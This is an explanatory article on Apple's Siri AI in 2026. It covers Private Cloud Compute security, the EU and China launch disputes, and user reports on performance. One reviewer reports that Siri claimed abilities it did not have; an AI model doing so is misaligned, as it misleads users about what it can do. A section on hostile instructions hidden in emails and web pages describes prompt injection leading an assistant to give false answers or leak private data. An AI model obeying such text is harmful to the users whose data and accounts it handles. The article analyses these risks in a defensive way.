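1. Apple publishes each version of the server software and records its digital fingerprint in a public log. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the software, and even a small change to the software produces a different code.
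2. The server's security hardware measures the software that is running and signs a statement of the result. This is called attestation.
3. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those in the log.
4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request for that server and sends it. If not, the server gets nothing.

The log makes it hard for Apple to give one group of users a secret version of the software. Their phones would not connect unless Apple published that version's fingerprint in the log, where researchers could notice it.

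But attestation shows only which software a server is running, and that software can still contain mistakes. In July 2026, Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, reported a software flaw that compromised PCC's privacy and security guarantees. Apple paid him $150,000 (Belfiore, 2026, *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*).

Selmanaj found the flaw using tools that Apple had released for this purpose. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a security guide, source code for some important parts and a Virtual Research Environment, which runs almost unmodified server software on a Mac. Testing this copy doesn't expose any real user's requests. Apple also offered rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Selmanaj's discovery shows that the protections were weaker than Apple had believed, but also provides good evidence that outside inspection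 works.

Apple also pays independent auditors to examine how it sets up, checks and protects PCC servers. The latest report that Apple listed on 20 July 2026 covers the twelve months to 30 April, which ended more than five weeks before Apple announced the move to Google's data centres. The auditors' reports are therefore useful evidence about Apple's own servers, but not about Google's. The auditors also give no opinion on Apple's AI services.

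### What changed in June 2026?

In June, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on servers with NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), Intel processors and Google's Titan security chips. Apple therefore had to protect users' data from Google, which operates the machines.

Part of its answer is confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate a program and its data so that even the computer's operator should not be able to see them. Encryption usually protects data while it is stored or sent over a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it, and someone who controls the computer might then be able to read it from memory. According to NVIDIA, before the system releases sensitive data, it also checks that the chips are genuine and that nobody has tampered with them.

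This isolation isn't perfect. In a side-channel attack, for instance, someone works out secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a computation takes, without reading the protected memory. Apple acknowledges such attacks in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* and says it does "not rely solely on confidential computing" to stop them. It applies its rules on access and transparency to all the software on the machine, including the parts outside the isolated area.

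Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. Apple can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The ledger is meant to protect against someone altering or replacing equipment before it reaches the data centre, or adding an unapproved machine to the system.

For any component that could leak user data, attestation must depend on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. A root of trust is the part of a system, usually in a chip, whose signature everything else relies on. With a single root, an attacker who stole that company's signing key might be able to pass off a tampered server as a safe one. With two, breaking into just Intel, NVIDIA or Google would not be enough, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*. The second root adds less protection if failures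 at the two companies are related, which they may well be, for example if the same attackers target both.

Apple's devices trust PCC software only if Apple has cryptographically approved it. Google therefore can't install its own version and still receive requests from iPhones. On each server, one program does the first processing of incoming data, and a separate, isolated virtual machine holds the encryption keys. The software that runs the model restarts often, so an attacker who breaks into it has less time to spy on later requests.

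InfoQ goes too far when it describes the result as cryptographic proof that no operator can access the data "at any point". The cryptography can prove that a server has approved hardware and software, but not that they will keep the data secret. That depends on how well they are engineered, and the flaw Selmanaj found in PCC shows that they can fail.

### Can governments get the data from Google?

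Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, argues that Apple moved part of PCC to Google because it needed Google's models, and then designed the privacy protections to make the move acceptable. He is probably right about the motive, since Cloud Pro came out of the two companies' collaboration, but the system can still be secure.

Sandhu also asks what happens if a government makes a demand that Google has to obey and Apple would not. If PCC works as Apple describes, Google has no past user requests to hand over. A government could order Google to record new ones, but changing the software would require Apple's approval, and phones would not use an unapproved version. Secret hardware tampering would be harder to rule out because Google controls the buildings, although the ledger and the two roots of trust make it more difficult.

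Saved conversations may be an easier target because they can remain in iCloud for years. If they aren't end-to-end encrypted, a government could demand readable copies from Apple without involving Google.

### Did Apple finish the protections?

On 8 June, Apple wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer test period. Three days later, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two engineers at Google, wrote that the platform "meets" Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. They may have meant the platform's design, since Apple had said that some protections were still to come.

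In July, Apple made its use of Google's servers more visible to testers by adding a pop-up for AI features that send data to Google Cloud, according to Christoffel (2026) in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*.

Apple doesn't seem to have announced that the full protections were in place, either when it released Siri AI on 14 September or since. In the privacy terms from that day, Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute doesn't store data or make it accessible to Apple, but it doesn't mention Google's servers or the gradual rollout. Apple may have finished the work on time without announcing it.

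Apple also promised to publish all the software for the new servers, release research tools and give researchers access to live PCC servers in a research mode. It planned to publish an updated security guide and details of the research programme later in 2026. In July, InfoQ still listed both as planned, and neither seems to have appeared by early December.

That delay matters more for Google's servers than it would for Apple's. Researchers can run a copy of Apple's own server software on a Mac, but a Mac can't reproduce a system built from NVIDIA, Intel and Google chips, so access to the real machines is especially valuable. Without that access and the updated guide, outsiders have to trust more of Apple's description. Researchers have tested the original PCC much more openly than the part that handles Siri AI's hardest requests.

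### Hostile instructions in emails and web pages

PCC is meant to stop people from spying on a request, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in an email, web page or document in the hope that a language model will follow them. The model receives the user's request and the retrieved text together, and it can't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't.

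The Context's *Privacy Is Going Into the Silicon* (2026), an anonymous commentary on NVIDIA's role, correctly says that confidential computing doesn't prevent prompt injection. A secure server can keep outsiders from reading a hostile email and still pass the instructions in it to the model.

The risk is greater for Siri AI than for a chatbot that only answers questions, because Siri AI can read private messages and text written by strangers, and can act in apps. If it followed a hostile instruction, it might give the user a false answer, change their data or share something private.

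Some of Apple's general safeguards should limit the damage. Siri can use only the actions that apps make available. When it asks for confirmation, a user who reads carefully can stop an unwanted message.

Confirmations help less when the action looks like something the user asked for, because people get used to tapping "yes". Siri may also skip them when it changes private content, and they can't catch a false answer, because there is no action to confirm. Excluding an app keeps hostile text in that app away from Siri AI, but excluding Mail would also stop Siri AI from finding the airline's message about the flight.

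Apple doesn't seem to have explained how Siri AI resists such instructions or published any test results, and outside researchers don't seem to have published tests of the released assistant. The iOS 27.3 test version increases the risk by letting Siri use health data, which is sensitive, and the full text of a page open in Safari, which a stranger may have written.

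## Why is Siri AI missing in the EU and China?

Apple is withholding Siri AI from iPhones in the EU because of a dispute over what access competitors should get. In China, generative AI needs government approval, and Apple has received it only for an older set of features.

| Region | iPhone and iPad | Apple Watch | Mac and Vision Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No | No | Yes |
| Mainland China | No | No | No |

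The EU row comes from Apple's 8 June statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026). The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) lists the Watch among the devices that get Siri AI, but the Watch needs a paired iPhone that has it, so Siri AI won't work on European watches either. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* reported that neither Siri AI nor the new Apple Intelligence features would be available in China at all.

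The situation seems unchanged as of early December. On 14 October, Luis A. (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence llegará a China con iOS 27.3 tras dos años* that iPhones and iPads in the EU still lacked Siri AI. Apple's list of announcements up to 13 November includes new languages for the assistant, but no launch in the EU or China.

### What the EU law requires

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to open some functions to competitors. Under Article 6(7), if a gatekeeper's own services can use a feature of its operating system, the gatekeeper must give other companies effective access to the same feature, free of charge. For example, if Siri AI can read a message about a potluck and save a recipe in another app, OpenAI could ask Apple to let ChatGPT do the same.

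The article lets a gatekeeper protect the security of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified. It has no grace period for new features. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

These duties apply only to products designated by the European Commission, the EU's executive. It designated iOS, the App Store and the Safari browser in September 2023, and iPadOS in April 2024. A product normally qualifies with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The iPad had somewhat fewer monthly users, but the Commission included it because it had far more business users than required and its audience was growing.

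The Mac and Vision Pro are much less common, and the Commission has not designated macOS or visionOS. Apple can therefore give Siri AI deep access to both devices without offering other assistants the same access.

### Apple's argument

Apple says that releasing Siri AI in the EU would immediately require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps. An assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app, without the user's "ongoing visibility and control". Apple points out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos, and to permanently alter files and account settings.

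Apple proposed the Trusted System Agent, software that would stand between other companies' assistants and the rest of the device. Apple says the agent would have let those assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this plan and every other proposal the company made.

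The danger Apple describes is real, but hostile emails and web pages threaten Siri AI in the same way. Apple's better argument is that Siri AI uses Private Cloud Compute, whereas another company might store the same messages on ordinary servers. "Any virtual assistant" would also include products from companies far less careful than OpenAI or Google. A permission screen would help, but only the user would see it, not the friends whose messages the assistant reads.

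The Mac weakens Apple's position, though. Mac users can let an app read most of their files, record the screen and control other programs, and Apple protects them mainly with permission settings. Apple could reasonably answer that phones hold more sensitive data and that their owners expect tighter limits. Still, Apple is willing to leave such decisions to users on the Mac.

### The Commission's answer

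Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, also cited privacy and security. In remarks quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, he confirmed "a few contacts" with Apple but said the company was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met essential EU standards in both areas. According to Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026), an AFP story, the EU's position is that Apple has to make products that follow the rules.

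Each side says the other's approach would leave users less safe. Outsiders can't easily judge which is right, because Apple's statement describes the Trusted System Agent in only one sentence.

Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that Apple's proposal would have protected privacy by limiting the data that virtual assistants could access. Those limits may help to explain the rejection. If they applied to ChatGPT but not to Siri, the proposal wouldn't have provided the equal access that Article 6(7) is meant to ensure. Apple's case is stronger if the limits applied to Siri too. The 18-month plan had a similar problem, since Siri AI would have had features during that time that its competitors didn't yet have.

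Later in June, Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, called the delay the "most serious negative outcome yet" of the DMA, according to a Euractiv report cited in Gadget Hacks' *Siri AI Delay in the EU*. In the German commentary *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa*, Nicolas (2026) found the delay less remarkable than the unusually sharp press release, which he saw as an early attempt to control how people understood the dispute. He also reported that critics considered it a deliberate strategy to put pressure on the EU.

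Meta had objected to this kind of argument before. In December 2024, Apple warned that Meta's requests for access under the DMA could let Meta read people's messages. Meta replied that Apple used privacy as an excuse whenever someone accused it of anticompetitive behaviour. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, but Meta's privacy record made Apple's warning easier to believe.

### Did the law force the delay?

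The DMA doesn't forbid Siri AI, and Apple had several ways to respond to it.

| Apple's options in the EU | Would the DMA allow it? | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, with equal access for competitors at once | Yes | Apple says this would be unsafe |
| Launch, and open access over 18 months | Not according to the Commission | Apple would risk a fine |
| Launch a version with less access to data and apps | Probably | It would lack much of what makes Siri AI useful |
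| Keep Siri AI off iPhones and iPads | Yes | Users go without it |

Apple chose the last option. Apple's headline, which attributes the delay to the DMA, is therefore only partly right. The law, as the Commission interprets it, ruled out the launch Apple wanted, and Apple then chose not to launch rather than accept the alternatives. Neowin's *Apple would rather delay Siri AI than open iOS to rival assistants* (2026) states this choice in its headline but omits that Apple had offered to open iOS later, through its own intermediary.

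As a third option, Apple could have released a chatbot that answers general questions and remembers the conversation but can't search messages or control apps. ChatGPT already works this way on European iPhones. Apple didn't discuss such a version in its statement. It might have disappointed users who had seen the full version, and it would have weakened Apple's complaint about the law.

Apple has also ended earlier EU delays, which makes the obstacle look less fixed than its statement suggests. In June 2024, it cited the DMA when it held back the first Apple Intelligence features in the EU, but it released them on iPhones there in spring 2025. It launched the AirPods' Live Translation feature outside the EU in September 2025 and brought it to the EU that December. Siri AI may take longer because it needs deeper access to other apps than those features did.

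Google faces such demands too. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should let competing AI services use the Android features that its own Gemini assistant relies on. That makes the Commission less likely to give Apple special treatment.

### Approval in China

Since 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to register their services. They must first assess the security of the service, and they are responsible for keeping forbidden political content out of its answers. Any such company must be on the regulator's list, according to *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout* (Tolomia, 2026). Apple was not on the list until July 2026, so Apple Intelligence was missing in China for almost two years after its release elsewhere.

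Before then, some Chinese iPhone owners briefly got AI features that Apple hadn't officially launched. City News Service reports that a visual search feature worked on the iPhone 16 and later models. Gurman suggested that Apple had activated it by accident. His reasons included that it appeared in the middle of the night and seemed to use Google's image search, which China blocks.

The official process went through several steps:

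1. On 15 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had registered seven AI services that run on phones. TechNode (2026) names Apple Intelligence among them, alongside services from the Chinese phone makers Huawei and OPPO.
2. By mid-October, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had issued permits for Apple to add Alibaba's models to iPhones. *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, attributes this to the South China Morning Post.
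3. On 4 November, Beijing time, Apple opened the features to developers in the first test version of iOS 27.3.
4. On 1 December, Apple released the third test version. According to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina, the public release is due the same month.

Chinese users will then get many of the features that other countries received in 2024 and 2025, including live translation, writing tools, notification summaries, better photo search and the 2024 improvements to classic Siri. For harder requests, Siri can pass a question, photo or PDF to Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, much as it passes requests to ChatGPT elsewhere. But *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), confirms that the update contains neither Siri AI nor the other Apple Intelligence features announced in June 2026. The update also lacks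 the Siri app.

### Why Google's help is a problem there

Techlicious attributes the delay to a requirement that generative AI in China run on models and infrastructure from locally licensed companies. That is roughly right but probably too strict, since Apple's own service is now on the regulator's list. A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 is more precise, directing companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use one that the authorities have registered.

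Google doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China. If Apple's most capable model is a customised Gemini, it would probably fail this test. A regulator might treat the four smaller models, which Apple refined using Gemini's outputs, either as Apple's own work or as products of an unregistered American model.

The servers may be a greater obstacle. Siri AI sends its hardest requests to Google's data centres, and Google Cloud has none in mainland China. Apple would have to send Chinese users' messages abroad, which Chinese data law restricts, or build an equivalent system inside the country. The July registration covered a service that runs on the device. TechNode also reports that code in a test version of iOS 27 described a Chinese edition that would process requests on the phone. It would not send them to Apple or to the local company supplying a required "security mechanism", which probably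 filters questions and answers.

A Chinese Siri AI would therefore need different models and perhaps different servers, but one is still possible. According to Gurman, Apple had tested the chatbot with Chinese models by January.

### Apple's Chinese partners

Apple has confirmed less about its partners than many headlines suggest.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Qwen works with Siri, Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence | Confirmed by Apple |
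| Alibaba's image model, Tongyi Wanxiang, has a permit for iPhones | Reported by the South China Morning Post |
| Baidu, a Chinese search company, also supplies technology | Reported, with conflicting accounts of who confirmed it |
| Apple trained its own model for China with Alibaba's help | Reported by Reuters from unnamed sources |
| Siri AI will come to China | Not announced |

Alibaba's role is the best established. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba. Apple confirmed the integration with Alibaba's Qwen shortly before testing began, according to TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026).

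The evidence for Baidu's involvement is weaker. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) cites one unnamed source who spoke to Reuters, while Techlicious writes that Baidu confirmed it. The November descriptions of the test version mention only Qwen, so Apple may have changed its plans since July.

Reuters reported that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China, citing three people familiar with the matter. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried the story in August. Neither Apple nor Alibaba responded to Reuters. If the story is right, Apple is the first foreign company with permission to offer its own AI model in China. The sources didn't make clear how that model would work with Qwen, or whether it could one day run Siri AI.

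### Travellers and people who move

Whether people lose Siri AI when they cross a border depends on Apple's rules as well as the law. When Apple withheld Live Translation in the EU in 2025, it blocked only people who were in the EU and had an Apple Account registered there, so an American on holiday in Rome could keep using it. If Apple applies the same rule to Siri AI, tourists will keep the assistant, but someone who moves to Rome and changes their account to Italy will lose it on their iPhone.

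For China, the place of purchase matters too. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* relays a February 2025 report that the requirement to use local models covered only devices bought in China. Under Apple's rules at the time, an iPhone bought in Shanghai couldn't use Apple Intelligence even after its owner moved to London. One bought in London lost the features only if its owner was in mainland China and had a Chinese account. Apple may change these rules when iOS 27.3 comes out.

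Apple hasn't published how many people in the EU and China would have Siri AI if it were available there. In 2023, under a separate law on online services, it reported that the iPhone App Store had about 100 million monthly users in the EU. The number missing out on Siri AI is much smaller, because many of those users have phones too old to run it.

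## How well does Siri AI work?

Siri AI is far better than classic Siri at answering questions and finding things in a user's own data, but it is often slower, and sometimes less reliable, at the short commands people already gave Siri every day. Both findings are based mainly on individuals' written accounts of their own devices. Nobody seems to have published a test of the released version that gives Siri AI, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini assistant the same list of requests and counts the successes.

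The nearest thing to a formal test is a list of 125 requests that David Pogue, a technology writer, tried in the week of the release. Pogue wrote the requests and judged the answers himself. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, reports some surprising successes and "a few failures", and thinks the failures show that Siri needs to connect to more apps, including Apple's Health app. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, found the list helpful for learning what to ask. The "100+" in that headline seems to come from the length of the list, not from a count of successful requests.

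### One day of requests

*A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026), published on 28 September, lists what Pogue asked Siri during a trip to a festival in Texas. Of the 14 requests logged from Wednesday evening to dinner on Thursday, 12 worked.

Most of the successes were in finding small facts that Pogue would otherwise have had to open an app and search for. While packing, he asked his watch what time his flight left. At the hotel desk, he got his loyalty number without holding up the queue. Siri found an interviewer's old job at CNN in an email from 11 September. It also used his photos to identify the barbecue restaurant from an earlier trip to Austin.

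In one of the two failures, Pogue asked for a photo of himself with Tim Cook. Siri found none because Cook wasn't among the people Pogue had named in his photo library. In the other, he asked for the closest food of any kind. Siri sent him to a vending machine about 450 feet away but didn't warn him that it was inside a locked federal building.

Twelve out of 14 is 86%, but the sample is small. Even if those 14 were a random sample of Pogue's requests, the result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 98%. They weren't random, since he picked a hectic day to show what Siri could do.

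### Finding things

*Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026), a podcaster's notes from late October, reports similar successes with the released version. While recording a video about an app called Blip, the podcaster wanted to know whether they had ever donated to it. In a second or two, Siri found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to make the donation. When asked about a delivery, Siri gave the date and time of a store pickup, with a link to the order email that lets the user check the answer.

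*4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026) describes a harder task that Siri AI handled successfully. Persaud had a holiday booking open in Mail and asked about getting from the airport to the resort. Siri found a group chat message in which a friend had confirmed that the transfer was free. Persaud then had Siri open a message to that friend to check that the transfer was booked. Classic Siri couldn't have connected the email on the screen with a message in another app.

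Siri can also offer information before anyone asks. When the podcaster phoned a Las Vegas hotel to change a reservation, Siri showed the confirmation number, which it had found in Mail, on the call screen while the phone was still ringing.

### Slower at the easy things

Several people who like Siri AI complain about its speed. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, calls it "*really* capable software" but says it takes several seconds to pause audio, which should be instant. The podcaster opens a garage door by speaking to an Apple Watch on the way home. With Siri AI, the command takes 5 to 10 seconds to reach HomeKit, Apple's smart-home system. Siri doesn't register the command unless the user keeps holding the watch's button for a full second after speaking.

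In *4 Disadvantages Of Using The New Siri (And How To Switch Back)*, Wirth (2026) goes further and recommends that many people turn Siri AI off for now. Wirth mostly uses Siri to turn on lights, set reminders and add calendar events, and says these requests now take at least twice as long. Wirth acknowledges that this is anecdotal and gives no measured times.

*Siri is broken*, a blog post by davep from 24 September, describes the worst delays, though it is only one user's account. Setting a timer or reminder on the watch took about 20 seconds when it worked, and more often it didn't work at all. Sometimes the watch reported that the main device wasn't available, although the iPhone was in the user's pocket. The same requests had been almost instant before the update, because the watch could process speech itself. Siri on the iPhone was no better, so a poor connection between the watch and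 the phone can't fully explain the problems. A fault in this user's setup or overloaded servers in the first days after release could explain the problems on both devices.

### Lists, locked phones and other apps

Some commands are unreliable as well as slow. Stinson (2026), in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now*, collects complaints from Reddit. One shopper had Siri mark off items on a grocery list, then asked what was left. Siri omitted some of the remaining items, and gave the same incomplete answer when the shopper tried again at home. Other users couldn't turn on lights or have messages read aloud without unlocking the phone, and some said Siri didn't recognise commands in their accents. These posts show that the problems exist, but not how common they are, because people whose assistants work have less reason to post.

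The podcaster had trouble with the locked phone too. Most requests for a reminder during a walk succeeded, but Siri sometimes replied that the iPhone had to be unlocked first, with no obvious pattern. Requests to send a message through Telegram usually worked, but Siri later began to reply sometimes that it couldn't send a telegram, and the podcaster wondered whether it had confused the app with the telegrams Western Union used to send.

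Persaud also reports that Siri sometimes appears on the screen, takes the question and then does nothing. It often answers from the iPhone when Persaud is speaking to the watch, sometimes when the phone is in another room. Classic Siri did this too, and the new models haven't fixed it.

Telegram partly worked, but reports seem to conflict on how many outside apps work with the public version. PhoneArena reported from Apple's September event that Siri could complete tasks in more than 300,000 apps, including WhatsApp and Outlook. Yet developers reportedly could start connecting apps to Siri AI only in the iOS 27.3 test versions. These reports could both be true if most of the 300,000 apps still use the older, narrower connections built for classic Siri.

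### Why would a better assistant be worse at timers?

Nobody outside Apple has traced where the delay comes from, so what follows is mostly inference from how such systems work. A language model writes its output one token at a time, which takes longer than running classic Siri's small classifier and parser, and a request to a server also has to travel there and back. The model's share of the delay is roughly

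delay = model calls × (network trip + time to read the input + output tokens ÷ tokens per second)

In a hypothetical example, the network trip takes 0.2 seconds, the model reads the input in 0.4 seconds, and it writes 30 tokens at 30 per second, so one call takes 1.6 seconds. If Siri needs one call to choose the action and another to check or phrase the result, the user waits 3.2 seconds. That wait is reasonable for finding an email but too long for pausing a song.

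To test whether Siri AI depends on servers, Wirth put an iPhone in airplane mode and gave it dozens of commands. None worked. Smart lights need a network anyway, but the phone should be able to save a reminder by itself. The complete failure is surprising because Apple places the orchestrator on the device, and it suggests that even simple requests pass through a server at some stage. Wirth blames the delays on the trip to the server and the phone's modest processor, but admits to having no concrete proof. The airplane mode test supports only the first explanation, and it doesn't measure how much time the trip adds.

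The podcaster's examples suggest that some of the worst delays may come from the links between devices rather than from the models. Siri searched old mail and reminders in a second or two, but took up to 10 seconds to pass on a garage-door command. If the model were the only cause of delay, the search should have been slower. The garage-door command came from a watch, which needs a supported iPhone nearby for Siri AI, so the request may have to cross two connections. HomeKit adds another step.

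Variable output could explain some intermittent failures, such as Siri sending a Telegram message on Monday and refusing to send it on Tuesday. Even a low error rate is noticeable when people repeat a command often. If someone gives ten simple commands a day and each succeeds 98% of the time, one will fail about every five days. Classic Siri could probably do better than that on timers, but it couldn't handle a request like Persaud's at all.

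The grocery list looks like a different problem, because Siri kept making the same mistake. A conventional program would read out every unchecked item, but Siri AI's search may have returned only part of the list, or the model may have shortened it.

Apple could avoid some of these problems by sending obvious commands straight to the old software, but it had already abandoned that kind of hybrid. The slower timers may be one drawback of using a single architecture for everything.

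People's opinions of Siri AI therefore depend heavily on what they ask it to do. Pogue mostly asked for information scattered across his apps, while Wirth mostly wanted it to control lights and set reminders, so their accounts could differ and both be accurate.

### Tests with fixed questions

In January 2025, One Foot Tsunami's *Not So Super, Apple* (2025) tested classic Siri by asking it who had won each of the 58 Super Bowls played by then. Even with generous marking, Siri got 20 right, or 34%. The questions have known answers, and the writer didn't select the ones Siri was likely to get right. Anyone could repeat the test with Siri AI, and the score would be more useful than further impressions.

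Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* comes closer to a fixed test of Siri AI, though it used the first test version, in June 2026. Heer, who writes the blog, repeated the requests from a 2010 demonstration of the original Siri app, as he had done with Apple's Siri in 2018.

| Request | What Siri AI did |
|---|---|
| A romantic Italian restaurant near my office | Handled it without trouble |
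| A table for two at a named restaurant tomorrow night | Couldn't book it, but offered to call the restaurant |
| A film in 3D IMAX | Found one cinema with 3D and one with IMAX, without explaining that neither had both |
| What's happening around here this weekend? | Showed his own calendar and an event from a marketing email |
| How about San Francisco? | Showed events there that weekend |
| "Take me drunk I'm home" | Gave driving directions to his house |

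Siri also responded inconsistently to the restaurant request. On some attempts it suggested adding the meal to the calendar, and on others it added the meal without being told to. The driving directions are a doubtful success, since the user had just mentioned being drunk. Heer concluded that Siri AI was better than any earlier Apple version and "almost as good as the original 2010 demo". Unlike the original app, Siri AI couldn't book a restaurant table or cinema tickets in June.

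Stuff, also using test versions, compared Siri AI with the Gemini assistant and then with ChatGPT by putting set questions to each. For the Gemini comparison, the writer had asked ChatGPT to suggest questions as a stress test. Questions of this sort mostly test the language model, and are less useful for judging whether Siri can find an email or move a meeting.

### What the betas add

The two longest reviews of Siri AI came out on release day, but their writers had spent the summer using beta versions, so the reviews are better evidence about the betas than about the finished software.

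Moren (2026), in *iOS 27 Review*, describes asking Siri, while driving alone, for an old podcast episode about the American Revolution. Siri found it even though he didn't subscribe to the podcast, and he said "Play that". Siri also found the date of a pool party in his wife's messages, and worked out which guest an ambiguous name referred to because the name appeared near that of the guest's partner. It added a flight to his calendar from a web page he had open. But when he asked through his AirPods how far away a skyscraper was, Siri plotted directions there instead.

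Siri's camera mode had mixed results in July. Smith found that it recognised a Muji pen, including its nib size, but not an Ikea cup. It also copied dates from a poster into a calendar.

Cult of Mac tried requests like those in Apple's keynote. Siri used two 1980s brochures to build a table comparing the Macintosh Plus with the Apple IIGS. It also found a year-old email exchange with a reader about failing capacitors, explained the fault, citing sources, and drafted a reply.

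Siri AI also answered general questions well and linked to its sources. However, *Siri AI Beta* (2026), a collection of summer impressions, quotes John Voorhees as finding some of its knowledge two to three weeks out of date. It also quotes him as finding a plan for a day in Chicago sensible but unexciting until he asked follow-up questions.

Reviewers disagreed about how often Siri made things up. By July, Techlicious hadn't caught it doing so once, and found that it told users when it couldn't find something. That month, Federico Viticci of MacStories wrote that it claimed abilities it didn't have. Both can be right, because a model may be accurate about facts it has looked up and still be wrong about which actions its software supports.

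Viticci's main complaint was inconsistency. A spoken question would produce the message "Uh oh, something went wrong", but the same question would work when typed a few seconds later. In *Siri AI broken*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user repeatedly got that message after asking for the date of the next Friday the 13th. Answering that requires only a calendar, so a gap in the model's knowledge probably wasn't the cause.

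The assistant seems to have improved by August. In *The New Siri AI*, Mayo found it "reliably intelligent" despite bugs, and good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use.

### Siri AI against ChatGPT and Gemini

In the most recent direct comparison, from 8 November, Persaud rates Siri AI below Google's Gemini assistant but says Apple is catching up. Part of the difference has little to do with intelligence, as Gemini was better at telling whether Persaud was speaking to a Pixel phone or a Pixel watch, and it rarely failed to respond. PhoneArena also preferred Gemini in September, after encountering a bug in its tests that cut Siri off mid-request.

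Siri AI did better than Gemini in one of the few comparisons that used a whole task. In June, Android Authority asked each assistant to find a lunch invitation in the user's messages, check the restaurant and arrange the lunch. Siri found the message, drafted the reply and scheduled the lunch on the first try. Gemini couldn't find the invitation in Messages, or a second test invitation in email, even after five minutes of back and forth. This was one task on one writer's accounts, and Google has had six months to improve Gemini since then, but it did test the ability Apple promised in 2024.

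Two TechRadar articles also favour Siri. *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* gave both assistants the same prompts for six weeks and concluded that Apple better understood what most people want from AI. *Siri AI vs ChatGPT* gave Siri five jobs normally reserved for ChatGPT's voice mode and found it better than expected.

ChatGPT is better at harder questions. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, calls Apple's models "subpar" and can't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. The gap is wider for agents, programs that work through long tasks by themselves. Viticci tried replacing OpenAI's Codex agent with Siri AI and concluded that this was the wrong way to judge it. Siri's advantage is its access to the phone. He found that even with less intelligent models, it could do more for most people on their own devices. MacStories reported in July that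 it could set several timers from one command.

Mayo points out that Siri can look at the screen but can't operate it, so it refuses any task for which no app has supplied an action, though it will often explain the steps. By contrast, Claude and Codex on a Mac will move the mouse and run commands until they finish the task.

The podcaster ran into this limit in October, after asking Siri how to dictate ideas into a note while walking and pausing to think. Siri recommended Voice Control, an accessibility feature, and explained how to use it, but couldn't turn it on. The resulting note was almost entirely nonsense. Siri's mistake was recommending Voice Control, which produced the bad transcription.

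The better assistant therefore depends on the task. Siri AI is a strong choice on an iPhone for questions about the user's own messages or calendar, while ChatGPT is safer for long research or difficult reasoning. Gemini is harder to rank because it lost the lunch test in June but came out ahead in the later accounts by Persaud and PhoneArena.

### Fixes since release

Apple has fixed at least one reported bug. Opening an old conversation in the Mac's Siri app sometimes made windows from unrelated apps appear. The podcaster reported this to Apple, and it had stopped by 30 October with macOS 27.2. Opening Siri from the keyboard still seemed to make a text-shortcut program paste whatever the user had last copied. The podcaster was nearly certain that Siri was to blame, but neither Apple nor the program's developer had confirmed it.

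Stinson reports that iOS 27.2 also made Siri better at remembering preferences and past conversations, and at using them to adjust its answers. If so, Siri AI now has some of the memory that Apple was still debating in January, although Apple's September privacy terms don't describe it.

iOS 27.3 should fill some of the gaps Snell identified by giving Siri AI access to health data and more apps. Its slowness is a separate problem, which the podcaster and Wirth were both still complaining about in the week after Apple released iOS 27.2.

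Users who mostly want timers and lights can go back to the older Siri. According to Stinson, they turn Siri off in the settings, turn it on again and choose "Siri Classic". They lose the conversations and the search of personal data. For someone like Wirth, who uses Siri mainly for quick commands, that may be sensible until Apple makes Siri AI faster.

### Usage and satisfaction

Apple said in September that people make more than 2.5 billion Siri requests a day, according to PhoneArena. The figure dates from before Siri AI's public release, so nearly all of those requests went to classic Siri. It also counts a request twice if it fails and the user repeats it.

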